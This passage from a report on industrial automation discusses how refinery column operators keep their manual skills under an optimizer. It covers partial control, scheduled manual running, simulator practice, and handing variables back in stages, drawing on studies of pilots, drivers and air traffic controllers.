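In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so findings from simple tasks can't predict performance in a complex plant. Their argument has merit, but it also limits how far findings from nuclear crews following procedures apply to a refinery operator working with an optimizer.

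### People and automation sharing the work

Most of these experiments varied how much of a single task the automation did. Under partial control, the optimizer may instead control the steam completely and leave the feed to the operators.

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, studied a somewhat closer case. Twelve pilots in a simulator followed a flight path, monitored lights and gauges, and engaged targets on the ground. Hancock automated only the targeting. In one condition the computer did all of it, and in another the pilot still decided when to release the weapon. The pilots responded to the lights and gauges faster when they kept the release decision, although Hancock had expected full automation to help them most with their other tasks.

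Keeping one decision may therefore help people stay alert to other things. But each trial lasted only four to six minutes, far too short for the pilots to lose any skill.

Hancock also describes a more natural division of control, in which automation holds an aircraft's altitude while the pilot steers left and right. The column's controls are harder to separate, because feed and steam both change the impurity.

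Partially automated cars are an inexact comparison for partial control of a plant. At level 2 automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises, which resembles an optimizer with all its variables enabled. Cruise control is closer to partial control, since the car holds the speed and the driver steers.

Still, research on level 2 cars shows that supervising automation can be hard work. Cooper (2024) tested 30 drivers with no experience of such cars on two interstate highways, before and after six weeks of practice. The drivers responded to a test signal more slowly with the automation on than when they drove themselves, which indicates a higher workload. Practice reduced the extra workload on the simpler highway but not on the more complex one. These results concern attention while the automation was working, so they don't show how well the drivers could take over.

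Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the evidence as mixed. Some studies found that drivers using partial automation had about the same workload as in manual driving, and others found that they looked away from the road much more often.

A column responds slowly, so its operators often have time to catch up on what the plant is doing before they act. But they may have to coordinate eight variables, while a driver has a steering wheel and two pedals. Lost skill and a poor understanding of the plant's state are therefore probably bigger problems for operators than reacting too slowly.

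### Practice that teaches the wrong lesson

Operators who practise on one variable while an optimizer adjusts another may learn the wrong effects. Suppose an operator always sets the feed and an MPC adjusts the steam. The MPC matches each extra unit of feed with one of steam, so the impurity ends at +2 whatever the operator does with the feed. After a few months, the operator may believe that feed has almost no effect on purity. But once the MPC stops adjusting the steam, each extra unit of feed raises the impurity by 1.

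Swapping the variables doesn't help. If the operator sets the steam, each extra unit of steam lets the MPC add a unit of feed until the feed reaches its limit, and the impurity again stays at +2.

On a real column, the MPC takes time to compensate, so an attentive operator would see the impurity rise for a while after adding feed. No experiment appears to have measured how much this kind of practice misleads operators. But the risk is a good reason not to count time under partial control as practice in running the column by hand.

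### Scheduled manual running

Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. This would let them see how the column responds without the optimizer's compensation. She gives reasons for the proposal but no experiment showing how much practice is enough.

The sessions have to be long enough for the operator to see how a slow process responds. In the textbook response described earlier, the output takes about 80 minutes to settle. Two hours would be more useful than half an hour, because an operator with only half an hour would have to hand the column back before seeing the full result of most moves.

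Longer sessions cost more. Suppose the operator runs the column with feed at +3 and steam at +2, which leaves a margin of 1 below the impurity limit. The profit is 7 an hour instead of 12, so a two-hour session costs 10, or about 10% of the profit from an eight-hour shift under the optimizer. A plant that held one session a week would lose only about 0.5% of the week's profit, but if it had five crews, each would practise once every five weeks.

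Some operators may welcome the practice. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She saw this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, partly because being skilled assures them that they could take over if needed.

The timing of manual running is a more serious limitation than its cost, because plants would schedule it for calm periods, while real takeovers tend to happen when something has gone wrong. Manual running can maintain an operator's sense of how much to adjust the steam, but it gives little practice in working out why the impurity is rising.

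### Simulator practice

Simulators can give operators practice with rare faults that they don't meet when running the plant by hand. Bainbridge says a very simple simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process. Operators need a detailed one only to learn fast, accurate reactions, although a simulator used to teach faults that show up as changes over time must reproduce those changes. Operators of a slow column might therefore be able to do much of their practice on a fairly simple simulator.

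McCormick considers detailed, model-based simulators the best remedy for lost skill, but said in 2012 that they were too expensive for most users and hard to maintain. Plants with a learned optimizer may already have a simulator, because suppliers often train the optimizer on one. Big West trained operators on an offline copy of its optimizer.

Engineers should check such a simulator before operators practise on it. In the earlier example of a misleading plant history, the trained model showed steam having no effect on impurity. Operators who practised on that model would learn the optimizer's mistake and might not think to add steam when they took over.

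Training simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies instead of a fixed response to each fault. On the column, an operator could practise restoring some margin, by adding steam or cutting feed, before looking for the cause. The instructor should sometimes stop the optimizer without warning when the steam is already at its maximum, so that adding steam isn't always the answer.

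### Handing variables back one at a time

When a takeover isn't urgent, an operator could take the variables back in stages. For example, if an MPC is holding the feed at +5 and the steam at +3, the operator could take over the feed and leave it at +5. The best steam move would still be +3, so nothing would change, and the operator could study the column before taking over the steam as well. Until then, the MPC will mask the effect of any feed move on the impurity, so this stage is better suited to observing the column than to testing feed moves.

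Taking over eight variables in a fixed order would involve seven forms of partial control instead of the 254 that free choice allows, and engineers could test all seven. But at 20 minutes for each variable, a complete takeover would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. A fault can return every variable to the operator at once, as with the Siemens connections described earlier, so operators would also need to practice sudden takeovers.

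No experiment appears to compare handing control back in stages with handing it all back at once. Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann (2024) studied automation that lets people decide when and how much to delegate, using an online task meant to represent work such as air traffic control. They focused on people's sense of autonomy and competence, which matters for job satisfaction but doesn't show whether those people could run a plant by hand. Hancock warns that when control switches repeatedly between manual and automatic, each handover creates problems of its own.

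Automation could also return tasks to operators when their attention drops. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a simulator with two levels of automation, the lower one for controllers whose vigilance is falling. At that level, controllers do more by hand, including resolving predicted conflicts. But the system also highlights aircraft they haven't looked at for a while, so any improvement could come from the highlighting instead of the manual work.

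Griffiths and colleagues' results are a further reason for caution, because their students handled missed conflicts worse when they were more tired or busier than usual. If an operator's attention is fading at 4 a.m. from boredom, controlling the feed may help, but an exhausted operator may control it badly. Managers who want operators to practise would do better to schedule the session near the start of a shift.
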